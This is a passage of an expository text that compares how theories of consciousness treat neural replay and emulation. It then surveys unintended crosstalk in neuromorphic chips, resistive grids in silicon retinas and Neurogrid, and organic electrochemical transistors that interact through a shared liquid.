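3. They cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and replay the spikes in both pieces. Further cuts could eventually scatter the neurons across the world.

At each step, the question is whether the participant still experiences green. Someone who thinks spikes alone cause experience must say yes every time, and so must accept that scattered neurons can share an experience. The table's three replay columns follow Gidon and colleagues' reading of the theories, and its last column applies the theories to an emulation on an ordinary computer.

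| Theory | Replay | Synapses blocked | Visual cortex removed | Emulation that calculates the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalist theories | Experience possible | Experience possible | Experience possible | Experience, if the organisation matches |
| Field theories | Experience continues | Experience continues | Experience may change | No experience from the calculated field |
| Integrated information theory | No experience | No experience | No experience | Depends on the hardware, not the program |

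The second step is harder for field theories than the table suggests. Gidon and colleagues assume blocking the synapses leaves the relevant field intact, but blocking the receiving channels would stop the synaptic currents that produce most of the slow field. A field theorist should therefore expect experience to change at this step unless the experimenters also recreate those currents.

Functionalists can also object as early as the first step, because they define a mental state by its role. During the replay, the neurons that normally respond to green would fire in the same way if the light were red or absent, and they have no influence on the button press. Their activity therefore no longer has the right role, even though it has the right pattern. Gidon and colleagues are probably correct that theories defined by patterns of activity allow experience here, but a functionalist who takes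 causal roles seriously can deny that there is any.

In its first step, the replay keeps something close to the brain's physical field but removes the neurons' influence on one another. The emulation keeps that influence in calculated form but has no such field. A field theorist could therefore accept the replay and reject the emulation, while this version of functionalism implies the reverse.

Integrated information theory has its own difficulty with the first step. If the replay began with the brain in exactly its original state, the neurons would mostly fire as recorded anyway, so the electrodes would have little to correct. Yet the theory implies that experience would vanish, because the neurons could no longer have responded differently. Its supporters can accept this, since they count possible interactions as well as actual ones, but they need to explain why unused possibilities make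 so much difference to what someone feels.

Gidon and colleagues point out that if experience requires neurons to affect one another, replaying the neural activity of severe pain throughout an animal's brain would be like anaesthesia, even if the animal cried out. But the animal would suffer if the activity itself is enough for experience. An emulation of a brain in pain raises the same problem, and adding an accurate ephaptic term would not resolve it.

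## Unintended electrical coupling in neuromorphic chips

A computer's electromagnetic fields come largely from the wiring of its chips. Current surges through this wiring whenever transistors switch, and each surge creates a magnetic field around the wire. In the early 2000s, security researchers recovered secret keys from smart cards by holding a small coil close to the chip. This worked because the currents depended on the data the chip was processing.

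In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden (2025) writes that engineers "go to great pains" to prevent these fields from interfering with circuits, whereas evolution could keep any interference that proved useful. The effort is needed because circuits on a chip influence one another. This crosstalk is a particular problem on mixed-signal chips, where a small stray signal can change the voltage on a silicon neuron's capacitor.

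### Neighbouring wires, shared silicon and shared power

Two wires that run side by side act as a capacitor. When the voltage on one of them changes by Vs, it pulls the voltage on the other in the same direction. If the second wire leads to a silicon neuron's membrane capacitor, the membrane voltage changes by

ΔV = Vs·Cc / (Cc + Cm)

Here Cc is the capacitance between the two wires and Cm is the membrane capacitance. The coupling grows with the length over which the wires run side by side and shrinks as the gap between them widens. A grounded wire between them blocks most of the coupling.

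Silicon-bulk coupling passes through the silicon on which the circuits are built, and engineers call it substrate coupling. It is the nearest thing on a chip to volume conduction in the brain. Switching transistors push small currents into the silicon, which change its voltage nearby. Other transistors respond because the silicon beneath a transistor acts as a weak second control terminal. If a current I enters the surface of a thick, uniform piece of silicon with conductivity σ, the voltage at distance r is

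V = I / (2πσr)

A current entering silicon at the surface produces twice the voltage it would deep inside a medium of the same conductivity, because it can spread only into the half-space below. Lightly doped silicon has a conductivity of around 10 siemens per metre, about 25 times that of grey matter, so one microampere produces about 0.16 mV a tenth of a millimetre away. In real chips, grounded contacts drain much of the current. Some wafers also have a highly conductive base that spreads the voltage almost evenly, so moving circuits further apart does little to reduce the coupling.

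Circuits also affect one another through shared supply lines. A supply line has some resistance, so the voltage at its far end drops when the circuits draw current, and every circuit on that line receives a lower voltage. Rapid changes in current cause a further drop because of the line's inductance. The currents can be large in BrainScaleS-1, a Heidelberg system that keeps hundreds of neuromorphic chips together on an uncut silicon wafer. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (Schmidt, Montes and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system's main analog and digital supplies can each deliver up to 200 amperes at 1.8 volts. At that current, a resistance of a tenth of a milliohm would lower the voltage by 20 mV. The power unit therefore measures the voltage as close to the wafer as possible and compensates for the drop.

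### A millivolt on a silicon membrane

Suppose a digital wire swings by 1.8 V next to a silicon neuron with a membrane capacitance of 1 picofarad, and the capacitance between them is 0.5 femtofarads (fF), or 0.0005 picofarads. The membrane voltage changes by

ΔV = 1.8 V × 0.5 fF / (0.5 fF + 1,000 fF) ≈ 0.9 mV

This is larger than the 0.3 to 0.6 mV shift that a theta-sized field causes in a cortical neuron, but silicon neurons usually work over a wider voltage range. On the 32-neuron mixed-signal chip in *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity* (2019), the average resting voltage is 384 mV and the average threshold is 554 mV. The table uses these voltages with the illustrative capacitances above.

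| Neuron and disturbance | Voltage shift | Distance to threshold | Share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon neuron, one neighbouring wire | 0.9 mV | 170 mV | 0.5% |
| Cortical neuron, theta-sized field | 0.3–0.6 mV | 20 mV | 1.5–3% |

The effect of one wire is therefore between a sixth and a third of the ephaptic effect, and six wires switching together in the same direction would roughly match the upper end of the ephaptic range.

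The bigger difference is how long the shift lasts. A theta field pushes a neuron the same way for half a cycle, or about 60 milliseconds. The voltage on a wire carrying a digital pulse rises and then falls, and the fall removes the charge that the rise added. On DYNAP-SE2, a chip with 1,024 silicon neurons, spikes travel as pulses lasting less than a nanosecond. Richter, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *DYNAP-SE2* that such short pulses would have almost no effect on the analog circuits. The chip needs circuits called pulse extenders to make them long enough for a silicon neuron to use, and these don't lengthen the pulse's effect on a neuron that merely lies near the wire.

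Coupling between the membranes of two silicon neurons would be more like ephaptic coupling, because the disturbance would follow a neuron's voltage. When a neuron on the 32-neuron chip fires, its membrane voltage drops from 554 mV to a reset value of 319 mV. If a 0.5 fF capacitance connected that membrane to a neighbour's 1 pF membrane, the neighbour's voltage would drop by about 0.12 mV, and that shift would fade only as charge leaked through the neighbour's membrane circuit.

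Such a small shift would probably not synchronise the two neurons, because silicon neurons are never exactly alike. *A reconfigurable on-line learning spiking neuromorphic processor* describes ROLLS, a chip with 256 neurons. When all of them received the same input current, their firing rates varied by an average of 9.4 per cent, which the paper calls extremely small for an analog chip. Two neurons whose rates differ by 9 per cent drift apart by about 9 per cent of a cycle with each spike. A shift of 0.12 mV changes the timing by only about 0.05 per cent of a cycle, assuming the voltage climbs steadily from reset to threshold. For the pair to stay synchronised, the coupling would have to be more than a hundred times stronger, or the neurons much better matched.

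### How designers keep circuits apart

A stray millivolt can do more harm at a transistor's control terminal, the gate, than on a membrane capacitor. Many silicon neurons run their transistors below the normal switching voltage. If the gate voltage drops by ΔV, the current then falls to a fraction

exp(−ΔV / ηVT)

of its previous value. VT is about 26 mV at room temperature, and η is typically around 1.4. A drop of 1 mV therefore reduces the current by nearly 3 per cent, and a drop of 10 mV by about 24 per cent. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021) notes that these circuits are compact and use little power but are highly sensitive to noise and to changes in supply voltage.

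One defence is to separate sensitive circuits from noisy ones. BrainScaleS-1 has separate analog and digital supplies. On one of its power boards, the designers placed two types of voltage regulator along different axes so that their coils would induce less noise. BrainScaleS-1's successor, BrainScaleS-2, keeps all analog signals inside the chip and communicates with the outside digitally, according to *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (Grübl, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020). Designers of mixed-signal chips also commonly surround sensitive circuits with guard rings, contacts that drain stray current from the silicon.

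Another defence is to represent each signal as the difference between two voltages. BrainScaleS-1 does this for spikes that travel across the wafer. The neuron circuit in *Mean Field Approach for Configuring Population Dynamics on a Biohybrid Neuromorphic System* (2019) represents the membrane voltage this way, using two copies of every capacitor. If a nearby switching signal adds 0.90 mV to one side and 0.88 mV to the other, the membrane voltage changes by only 0.02 mV. For the same reason, a voltage that changes equally all around a biological neuron does not affect it.

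That circuit is also a switched-capacitor design, which moves packets of charge at set times instead of relying on tiny continuous currents. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches* reports that this design makes a neuron less sensitive to noise and supply variations, but the clocked control circuits can use a significant share of the system's power.

Calibration deals with errors that stay constant. In BrainScaleS-1, each synapse stores its strength as a four-bit number, and unwanted capacitance in the circuit adds a small error for each bit that is switched on. Schmidt and colleagues estimate these errors from recordings and allow for them when setting synapse strengths. A fixed correction works less well for crosstalk that varies with the activity of neighbouring circuits.

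### Crosstalk through a shared memory

In *Evaluation of the Calix Calibration and the CapMem Crosstalk*, an internship report from Heidelberg, Hinterding (2024) measured a form of crosstalk on the BrainScaleS-2 chip. The chip has 512 neurons in four groups of 128, and an analog memory supplies each group with 24 adjustable voltages and currents per neuron. When many cells of this memory hold the same digital setting, the voltages and currents they supply change.

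In one experiment, Hinterding gave a neuron a setting of 10, on a scale from 0 to 1,022, for its membrane time constant, which measures how quickly a disturbance to its voltage dies away. The neuron's average time constant differed by 75 microseconds depending on whether the other 127 neurons in the group had random settings or the same setting of 10. BrainScaleS chips run 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than a brain, so this corresponds to at least 75 milliseconds of biological time, several times the time constant of a typical cortical neuron.

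That was an extreme case. In the chip's default calibration, at most 19 of the cells in the group Hinterding examined shared any one non-zero setting. When up to about 20 neurons shared a setting, the time constant changed by no more than 20 per cent.

The crosstalk may come from disturbances to the ramp, a signal that sweeps through the whole range and from which the memory generates its voltages and currents. The neuron set to 10 was affected when all the others were set to 8 or 9, but not when they were set to 11. This would make sense if the ramp reached the lower settings first and many cells responding at once briefly disturbed it. Slowing the ramp reduced the crosstalk, although it also changed the time constant itself. The calibration software uses a simpler method, adding small random amounts to settings that would otherwise start out identical.

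Unlike ephaptic coupling, this crosstalk depends on the neurons' stored settings rather than on their spikes, and it seems not to depend on distance. Hinterding found a similar effect on the resting voltage and saw no significant difference between four neurons at different positions in the group.

### Crosstalk between neighbouring lines

Distance did matter in experiments reported in *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues, 2026). The chip contains arrays of 16 by 16 memory cells rather than spiking neurons. The cells multiply inputs by stored weights, the basic operation of an artificial neural network. Each input is a pulse on one of 16 lines, and larger inputs have longer pulses. During the pulse, each cell on the line passes a current that depends on its weight, and an amplifier at the end of each column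 adds up the charge.

The group switched on two lines separately and added the results, then switched on both together. In an ideal array the two totals would be equal, but crosstalk made the cells pass less current when both lines were active. The discrepancy was largest for closely spaced neighboring lines, smaller for neighboring lines with a wider gap, and smallest for lines with another line between them. Simulations that included the capacitance between nearby parts reproduced this order. The standard design software ignored one of these capacitances because it treated a metal conductor in between as a perfect shield, so the group calculated it separately.

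The cells also affected one another through the shared line of each column. The amplifier should hold this line at a fixed voltage, but the voltage drops as the cells together draw more current, and every active cell in the column then passes less current. With the group's typical value for the amplifier, a current of 100 nanoamperes lowers the voltage by about 7 mV.

To find out which effect mattered more, the group compared the chip's outputs with a model's predictions for small images of handwritten digits. The signal-to-error ratio was 32.6 when the model included neither effect, 36 with the voltage drop alone, 58.6 with crosstalk alone and 67.1 with both. Crosstalk therefore accounted for more of the error on this chip, though this could change with a larger array or different images.

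The group then calculated what the two effects would do to three neural networks. The error rate rose by about 2 percentage points in the smallest, 15 in a larger digit-reading network and 22 in one that classifies photographs. Filippeschi and colleagues retrained the networks with both effects included instead of redesigning the chip. The smallest recovered almost all of its lost accuracy, and the other two became more accurate than they had been without the effects.

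This doesn't mean that crosstalk helped the retrained networks. The original networks had learned with precise numbers, but the group tested them with inputs and outputs rounded to five bits. Retraining let the networks adapt to the rounding as well as the crosstalk. To show that crosstalk was useful, the group would have to compare these networks with ones retrained for the rounding alone.

### Why digital circuits recover at every step

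A digital circuit treats any voltage near zero as a 0 and any voltage near the supply voltage as a 1. On a chip with a 0.8 V supply, crosstalk might raise a wire from 0 to 0.1 V, but the next logic gate still reads a 0 and produces a clean output. In a clocked chip, the circuits that store results read their inputs only around each clock tick. Designers leave enough time between ticks for signals to settle, including any delayed by crosstalk.

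Errors can accumulate on an analog membrane because it has no correct level to return to. If 100 disturbances each added 0.9 mV to a capacitor and no charge leaked, its voltage would be off by 90 mV. A digital chip that stored the membrane voltage as a number would still have the correct value after 100 disturbances of that size.

This protection fails if a disturbance is large enough to turn a 0 into a 1. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of a computer's memory so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose or gain charge, and some of their bits change. Stray fields too weak to flip a bit don't affect the result of a digital calculation.

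### Crosstalk and the five tests

The table applies the first four tests for field-level coupling to the three routes by which crosstalk spreads.

| Test | Neighbouring wires | Silicon bulk | Shared supply line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many units generate it | Usually only a few | Yes | Yes |
| It spreads without dedicated wires | Yes | Yes | In part, through one wire that all the units share |
| It depends on distance and orientation | Mainly on distance | On distance, but only weakly on some wafers | On position along the line |
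| It acts back on the units that generate it | Yes, but weakly | Yes | Yes |

The silicon bulk is the part of the chip most like the brain's extracellular fluid. But digital circuits cause much of the electrical disturbance in it, so the disturbance reflects the neurons' activity only indirectly, through the traffic their spikes create. Emissions from the chip that reach only an attacker's coil fail the fourth test.

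The fifth test is whether the coupling changes the units' collective behaviour. Neither set of measurements shows crosstalk synchronising silicon neurons. Hinterding measured the properties of individual neurons but not the relative timing of their spikes, and Filippeschi and colleagues' cells do not spike. Their column line changes the cells' combined output, but the cells have no rhythm of their own for it to coordinate. There is a better case that crosstalk was useful in Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit from the 1990s, though that circuit had no silicon neurons either.

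Programmed synapses can synchronize neurons on a neuromorphic chip, so synchrony alone is not evidence of crosstalk. Schmidt and colleagues ran a chain of 19,000 silicon neurons in 190 groups on BrainScaleS-1, and a volley of spikes stayed compact through to the last group. The programmed synapses between the groups are enough to explain this.

Synapses should be easier to rule out on a chip than in a brain slice, because an experimenter can delete every programmed connection. The neurons would also need to fire without input, which BrainScaleS-1 makes them do during one stage of its calibration by setting their resting voltage above the threshold. The experimenter could then adjust pairs of neurons to fire at almost the same rate and check whether their spikes synchronised. If adjacent pairs did so more often than distant ones, coupling between neighbouring circuits would be a likely cause.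 If distance made no difference, the neurons might be affecting one another through the supply line or all responding to noise from outside the chip. Switching off half the neurons would help to distinguish these explanations, because it would weaken the neurons' effect on the supply but leave the outside noise unchanged.

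## Resistive grids as substitutes for conduction through tissue

Some designers have deliberately made a circuit's position on a chip affect its behaviour, which crosstalk does by accident. They add a resistive grid, a mesh of resistors (or transistors that act as resistors) that spreads a signal among neighbouring circuits. Carver Mead and Misha Mahowald built the first well-known example at Caltech in the 1980s, as part of a chip that imitates the retina.

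### The silicon retina

A camera with one exposure setting for the whole picture loses detail in either the sunlight or the shade. The retina loses less because it compares the light at each point with the average nearby. Its horizontal cells compute this average. Gap junctions join them into a continuous sheet, in which a voltage spreads from cell to cell and fades with distance.

*A Silicon Model of Early Visual Processing* (Mead and Mahowald, 1988) describes a chip that does the same with 48 × 48 pixels, each made of three parts, on a quarter of a square centimetre of silicon.

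1. A light sensor produces a voltage proportional to the logarithm of the light's intensity. An object twice as bright as its background therefore gives the same voltage difference in dim light as in bright light.
2. The sensor drives one node of a hexagonal grid, and resistors join that node to its six neighbours. The node's voltage settles at a weighted average of the nearby sensors' voltages.
3. An amplifier outputs the difference between the sensor's voltage and the node's.

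Evenly lit areas produce almost no output, because each sensor matches its local average. Edges produce a large output, because sensors on the bright side raise the average on the dark side, and sensors on the dark side lower it on the bright side. The grid has some capacitance, so the average lags behind the image. A sudden flash therefore causes a strong response that shrinks as the average catches up. Cells in the retina of the mudpuppy, a salamander, respond in much the same way.

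The chip reproduces some visual illusions. People see a grey square on a black background as brighter than an identical square on white. In Mahowald's thesis, *VLSI Analogs of Neuronal Visual Processing*, the chip's output was positive for the square on black and negative for the square on white.

### How far a signal spreads

The distance a signal travels depends on how easily current moves sideways and how easily it escapes. Consider a single row of nodes, with a resistance R between neighbours and a conductance G from each node to a reference voltage. In the silicon retina, that reference is the voltage of the node's own sensor. To find the effect of one sensor, set all the others to zero. At every other node n, the current arriving from the two neighbours must equal the current leaking away:

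(Uₙ₋₁ − Uₙ)/R + (Uₙ₊₁ − Uₙ)/R = G Uₙ

Suppose the voltage falls by the same factor γ from each node to the next. Substituting this into the equation gives

γ + 1/γ = 2 + RG

The solution that fades with distance is γ = 1 + RG/2 − √(RG) √(1 + RG/4). When RG is small, this is very close to e^(−√(RG)), so the voltage decays exponentially, with a decay length of

L = 1/√(RG) nodes

If the sideways resistors are 1 megohm (MΩ) each and the path to the reference is 100 MΩ, RG is 0.01 and L is 10 nodes. The voltage falls to 37 per cent of its starting value after 10 nodes, 14 per cent after 20 and 5 per cent after 30.

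The thesis also derives how much a sensor contributes to the voltage of its own node, which is a fraction 1/√(1 + 4/RG) of the sensor's voltage, or only 5 per cent in this example. The other sensors contribute fractions of their voltages that shrink with distance. All the fractions add up to 1, so each node's voltage is a weighted average of the sensor voltages.

The same mathematics describes a dendrite, whose space constant is √(rm/ri). R corresponds to ri, the resistance inside the dendrite, and G to 1/rm, the leak through its membrane. But cable theory also has a term containing the voltage outside the dendrite, which the grid's equation lacks.

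Mahowald tested the theory by moving an edge across the chip. The response decayed exponentially on either side, and the decay length changed with the control voltages as predicted. However, the measured length differed by a factor of about two from the length calculated from the transistors' dimensions.

A grid also saves wire. Each pixel needs six units of wire, however far the signal spreads. Wiring each pixel separately to every other pixel in its neighbourhood would take an amount per pixel that grows with the square of the neighbourhood's radius, reaching more than 100 units at a radius of six.

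### Transistors in place of resistors

Mead and Mahowald built their resistors from transistors because the manufacturing process they used offered no ordinary resistors with high enough resistance. The transistor circuits behave like ordinary resistors for voltage differences of up to about 100 mV. Above that, the current stops rising, which limits how much a broken pixel can affect its neighbours.

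Vittoz and Arreguit (1993), in *Linear networks based on transistors*, generalised the approach. They reported that transistors alone can replace any network of linear resistors in which only the currents matter. This is surprising, because a transistor running below its normal switching voltage is far from linear. The current between its two ends is

I = I₀ e^(κVg/VT) (e^(−Va/VT) − e^(−Vb/VT))

Here Va and Vb are the voltages at the ends, Vg is the gate voltage, VT is again about 26 mV, and I₀ and κ are constants of the transistor. The current is proportional to the difference between the two terms in the brackets, not to Va − Vb. If those terms, rather than the voltages, represent the signal, the transistor obeys Ohm's law. Vittoz, in *Analog VLSI Signal Processing*, calls the transistor's equivalent of a conductance a pseudo-conductance.

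Physically, each of the two terms is proportional to the concentration of charge carriers at one end of the transistor. Carriers diffuse from the end with the higher concentration to the end with the lower, as ions do through the pores of a gap junction. In *A Contrast Sensitive Silicon Retina with Reciprocal Synapses*, Boahen and Andreou used this diffusion to imitate a gap junction with a single transistor, which they call a diffusor. Its gate voltage sets how easily the carriers pass, over a range of at least 100,000 to 1. With their κ of about 0.75, raising the gate voltage by 80 mV makes the connection ten times more conductive, which makes the signal spread about three times as far if the leak stays the same.

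A grid can also work without a leak. In *MOS-Based RC Networks for Time-Controlled Gaussian Filtering*, single transistors again replace the resistors, and each node has a capacitor. The image starts as a pattern of charge on the capacitors and blurs more the longer the charge spreads.

### Feedback from the grid to the sensors

In the 1988 retina, the sensors determine the grid's voltages, but the grid does not affect the sensors because an amplifier between each sensor and its node prevents current from flowing back. Mead and Mahowald later added feedback by connecting each node to its sensor through a capacitor, so that a rise in the local average reduced the sensor's output.

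Mahowald measured the effect on a test chip. When the grid's voltage stayed fixed, as it nearly does when a small spot of light appears, the sensor's output changed by 430 mV for each 2.7-fold change in brightness. When the grid's voltage followed the sensor's output, as it does when the whole scene brightens, the output changed by only 61 mV. Feedback made the sensor about seven times more sensitive to local differences than to overall brightness. It also amplified the differences between imperfectly matched transistors, so the sensors needed a slow adaptation circuit to cancel them.

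Feedback also shortens the spread, because it multiplies the leak conductance by 1 + H, where H is the strength of the grid's effect on the sensor. The capacitances estimated for the test chip give an H of about 6, which would reduce a decay length of 10 nodes to just under 4.

Boahen and Andreou's 90 × 92-pixel retina has one grid for the light-sensitive cells and another for the horizontal cells. The light-sensitive cells excite the horizontal cells, which inhibit them in return. Coupling the light-sensitive cells to one another blurs the image slightly but averages out noise, which makes faint features easier to detect. Zaghloul's *Optic Nerve Signals in a Neuromorphic Chip I* describes a later retina model that kept both grids. According to the thesis, two grids coupled by feedback may develop spatial oscillations, which can make such designs hard to control.

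### Neurogrid and later chips

Resistive grids help process images in retina chips, and they can also help spiking neurons communicate. When a chip delivers spikes only by address, sending one spike to 100 neurons requires 100 programmed connections. Neurogrid, a Stanford system with more than a million silicon neurons on 16 chips, delivers the spike to one location, and a grid of transistors spreads the resulting synaptic input to nearby neurons.

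According to *Neurogrid*, Stanford University's web page about the system, a radius of six neurons lets one programmed connection make about 100 synapses, which raises the possible number of synaptic connections from 60 million to six billion. The figure of 100 is plausible, since a circle with a radius of six contains about 113 grid points. But each group of about 100 connections carries the same signal, with strengths that depend on distance, so the chip can't strengthen one connection without changing its neighbours.

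*Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) describes Neurogrid's grid as a model of gap junctions, while Stanford describes it as a model of an axon's local branches. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the circuit works like a gap junction but spreads synaptic input, as an axon's branches do, rather than the neurons' membrane voltages.

*Braindrop* (Neckar, Fok and colleagues, 2018) describes a 4,096-neuron chip of the same name, whose designers kept the grid mainly to save energy. Each group of neurons on the chip represents a quantity, and each neuron should respond to a different mixture of the inputs. The exact mixtures matter little as long as they vary enough, so the chip sends digital signals to a few entry points on the grid, and the neurons between them receive blends. For a quantity with two dimensions, four entry points can serve 256 neurons, which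 cuts this part of the digital traffic by a factor of 64. Switches can disconnect the grid between neighbouring groups so that they don't interfere with each other.

DYNAP-SE2 also has an optional resistive grid, which spreads one type of excitatory input among neighbouring neurons. Richter and colleagues report that it is off by default. Fully digital chips such as TrueNorth and Loihi 2 have no analog voltages to spread, although a program could calculate the same averages.

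Some designers now want components to affect each other less. *Functional Interface Blocks for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) argues for circuits that decouple silicon neurons from memristors, devices whose resistance stores the strength of a synapse. When neurons and memristors are connected directly, they alter each other's operating voltages and currents.

### Where a grid differs from tissue

The clearest difference between a resistive grid and tissue is how quickly a signal fades with distance. In a row of nodes with a decay length of 10 nodes, the voltage 100 nodes from the source is about one eight-thousandth of the voltage 10 nodes away. In tissue, the same tenfold increase in distance reduces the voltage from a dipole to a hundredth and the voltage from a single source to a tenth.

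This difference arises because each node of the grid leaks some of the current to the reference, whereas current in the brain's fluid weakens only by spreading through a larger volume. A three-dimensional grid without a leak would follow the same law as tissue, but a chip's circuits lie in a thin layer. The exponential fall also means that distant nodes contribute little, even combined. In the ten-node example, those more than 30 places away supply about 5 per cent of the local average. Distant cells may contribute a much larger share of a brain's field if they are aligned and synchronised.

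The silicon retina's grid also has no separate voltage for the space outside the cells. Each node represents the inside of a horizontal cell, and the resistors connect the inside of one cell to the inside of another. Current flows from the higher voltage to the lower, which always brings the two voltages closer together. In ephaptic coupling, voltage spreads through the space outside the cells, and a rise in that voltage can inhibit a neuron.

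The retina's output amplifier does something similar when it subtracts the grid's voltage from the sensor's. But every sensor contributes to the grid with the same sign, so their effects add up under uniform light, whereas the effects of a neuron's sources and sinks partly cancel.

Orientation has no effect in these grids, because a node has one voltage and no ends, and its resistors are the same in every direction. Turning a silicon neuron around while keeping its connections would change nothing, whereas turning a pyramidal cell upside down reverses a field's effect on its soma. A grid's capacitance also delays the spread of a signal, while the field in tissue spreads almost instantly.

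### Grids and the five tests

The table applies the tests for field-level coupling to three of these designs.

| Test | 1988 retina | Retina with feedback | Neurogrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many units generate the influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It spreads without dedicated wires | In part | In part | In part |
| It depends on distance and orientation | Distance only | Distance only | Distance only |
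| It acts back on the units that generate it | No | Yes | Only through programmed connections |
| It changes collective behaviour | No | It changes the sensors' outputs but not a rhythm | Probably, through shared input |

The grids only partly pass the test about wires. A signal can reach distant nodes through the shared mesh, but each resistor joins two particular neighbours, as a gap junction does. In Neurogrid, a neuron's spike enters the grid only if a programmed connection sends it there. Neighbours that receive the same input will tend to fire together, as would neurons with ordinary synapses from a common source. The retina with feedback comes closest to field-level coupling, although its sensors don't spike and have no rhythm to synchronise.

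A continuous film can replace the mesh. *Protonic Nickelate Device Networks for Spatiotemporal Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) describes devices built on a shared film of nickelate, a metallic oxide. Each device has a small hydrogen-containing region, which conducts about a thousand times less well than the film around it. A voltage pulse on one device changes the voltage in the film, and with it the electric field across the hydrogen-containing regions of the others. The devices respond to a voltage in a medium outside them, which resembles ephaptic coupling more closely than a resistive grid does.

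But the film conducts so well that distance hardly affects the coupling. Its strength depends on the resistances of the hydrogen regions and on the applied pulses. Position would matter as it does in the brain only if the film's own resistance were comparable to that of the hydrogen regions, so that the film's voltage varied noticeably from place to place.

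## Artificial devices that interact through a shared liquid, heat or magnetic field

Some electronic devices work while immersed in salt water, which resembles the brain's extracellular fluid more closely than a solid film does. Most use PEDOT:PSS, a polymer that carries electronic current and also lets in ions from the liquid. When the liquid's voltage rises, positive ions enter the polymer and reduce the number of mobile charges, so less current flows. A strip of this polymer between two metal contacts is called a channel, and adding a third electrode in the liquid to control it makes an organic electrochemical transistor.

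### How polymer channels affect one another

Cucchi, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *In-Liquido Computation with Electrochemical Transistors and Mixed Conductors for Intelligent Bioelectronics*, use a simple equation for the current:

I = G₀ [1 − (Vg − Vd/2)/Vp] Vd

Here G₀ is the channel's conductance, Vg is the voltage on the electrode in the liquid, Vd is the voltage between the channel's ends, and Vp sets the voltage needed to switch the channel off. The current depends on the difference between the outside voltage and the channel's average voltage, Vd/2. A neuron depends on a similar difference, and a rise in the outside voltage inhibits both the channel and the neuron.

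Unlike a neuron, the channel also responds when the outside voltage rises equally all around it, because wires hold its ends at fixed voltages.

Two channels in one liquid affect each other even without a control electrode. If their voltages are V₁ and V₂, the current in the first is

I₁ = G₀ [1 − (V₂ − V₁)/2Vp] V₁

and swapping the subscripts gives the current in the second. With V₁ at 0.1 V, V₂ at 0.3 V and Vp at 1 V, the first channel carries 10 per cent less current than it would alone in this model, and the second carries 10 per cent more. But the interaction stops there. The power supplies fix V₁ and V₂, so a change in one channel's current does not alter its effect on the other. In the brain, a neuron that responds to the field goes on to change the field.

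### Sixteen devices in one bath

In *Neuromorphic device architectures with global connectivity through electrolyte gating*, Gkoupidenis, Koutsouras and Malliaras (2017) immersed a four-by-four grid of PEDOT:PSS channels in salt water. Each channel was 50 micrometres square and 5 mm from its nearest neighbours. They applied voltage pulses to one end of a channel as its input and measured the current at the other end as its output. A separate electrode set the voltage of the liquid.

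Raising the liquid's voltage weakened the output of all 16 devices, almost to zero at the highest voltages. The electrode's position in the bath made almost no difference. In pure water, which contains few ions, the same voltages only partly suppressed the output. Gkoupidenis and his co-authors compare this control to the way hormones and other chemicals regulate the whole brain. That comparison fits better than one with ephaptic coupling, because one outside source controls every device in the same way.

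The group then made the liquid's voltage oscillate, which alternately blocked the input pulses and let them through. In one version, the voltage kept the channels switched off most of the time and let pulses through once a second. The oscillation acted as a clock for the whole array, but the experimenters' equipment generated it, and the devices had no rhythm of their own.

A pulse at one device's input also directly changed the outputs of others, although no wire joined them. Gkoupidenis and colleagues call these links soft connections. In the original salt solution, the effect was about 5 per cent as strong as that of a device's own input. It fell to about 2 per cent when the salt was a hundredth as concentrated, and to roughly zero in pure water. This is good evidence that ions in the liquid carried the signal.

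In the last experiment, the group sent pulses to three inputs at varying intervals and measured the output of another device. The output was largest when all three pulses arrived together, with smaller peaks when only two did. This resembles coincidence detection in the auditory system.

The combined response was only slightly larger than the sum of the separate responses. If each pulse produced one unit of output, two together would produce about two units and three together slightly more than three. A circuit that responded only above, say, 2.5 units could detect triple coincidences. The liquid adds the pulses, but another component has to apply the threshold, as a neuron does when it responds to the sum of several fields.

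### When distance matters

For slow signals, the distance between devices in a salt bath hardly matters. The boundary between the liquid and each device acts as a capacitor, and these capacitors limit slow currents much more than the liquid's resistance does, so the voltage is nearly the same throughout the liquid. Distance matters little in the nickelate film for the same reason.

Faster signals depend on distance because charge takes time to cross the liquid. If the liquid's resistance is R and the channel's capacitance is C, the effect of a voltage step after time t is a fraction

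1 − e^(−t/RC)

of its final value. Koutsouras, Amiri and colleagues (2021), in *An Iontronic Multiplexer Based on Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Multiterminal Organic Electrochemical Transistors*, measured this with a grid of 25 electrodes and a single channel 15 mm long. The resistance rose in proportion to distance and was 6.6 times greater for some electrodes than for others, while the capacitance varied by less than 10 per cent. A very short pulse from the electrode with the most resistance would therefore have about 15 per cent of the effect of one from the electrode with the least. A long pulse would have about the same effect from either.

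Koutsouras and colleagues used these timing differences to tell which electrode had sent a signal. A neuromorphic chip needs an address to identify the sender, but here the signal's path through the liquid supplied that information. The method works only with a suitable geometry. With a channel only 20 micrometres long, the resistance varied by less than 20 per cent across the grid.

For most engineers, coupling through the liquid is a nuisance. A logic gate with two inputs is hard to build when both inputs affect every transistor in the bath. Cucchi and colleagues describe demonstrations in which each transistor had its own drop of liquid, but this is impractical outside a laboratory because small drops evaporate quickly. Solid or gel electrolytes work better because a manufacturer can divide them into separate patches. A gel can also serve as a shared medium. *Synaptic devices with sodium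 alginate ionic gel gating for global regulation* (2024) describes gel-based transistors with a common control that could strengthen or weaken their responses, and a three-by-three array that learned simple images.

### Synchrony from a shared clock

In 2019 Gkoupidenis and other colleagues studied the common oscillation again in *Functional Connectivity of Organic Neuromorphic Devices by Global Voltage Oscillations*. This time, each device received its own independent random input. The outputs still synchronised at a particular phase of the oscillation, much as neurons can lock to a brain rhythm.

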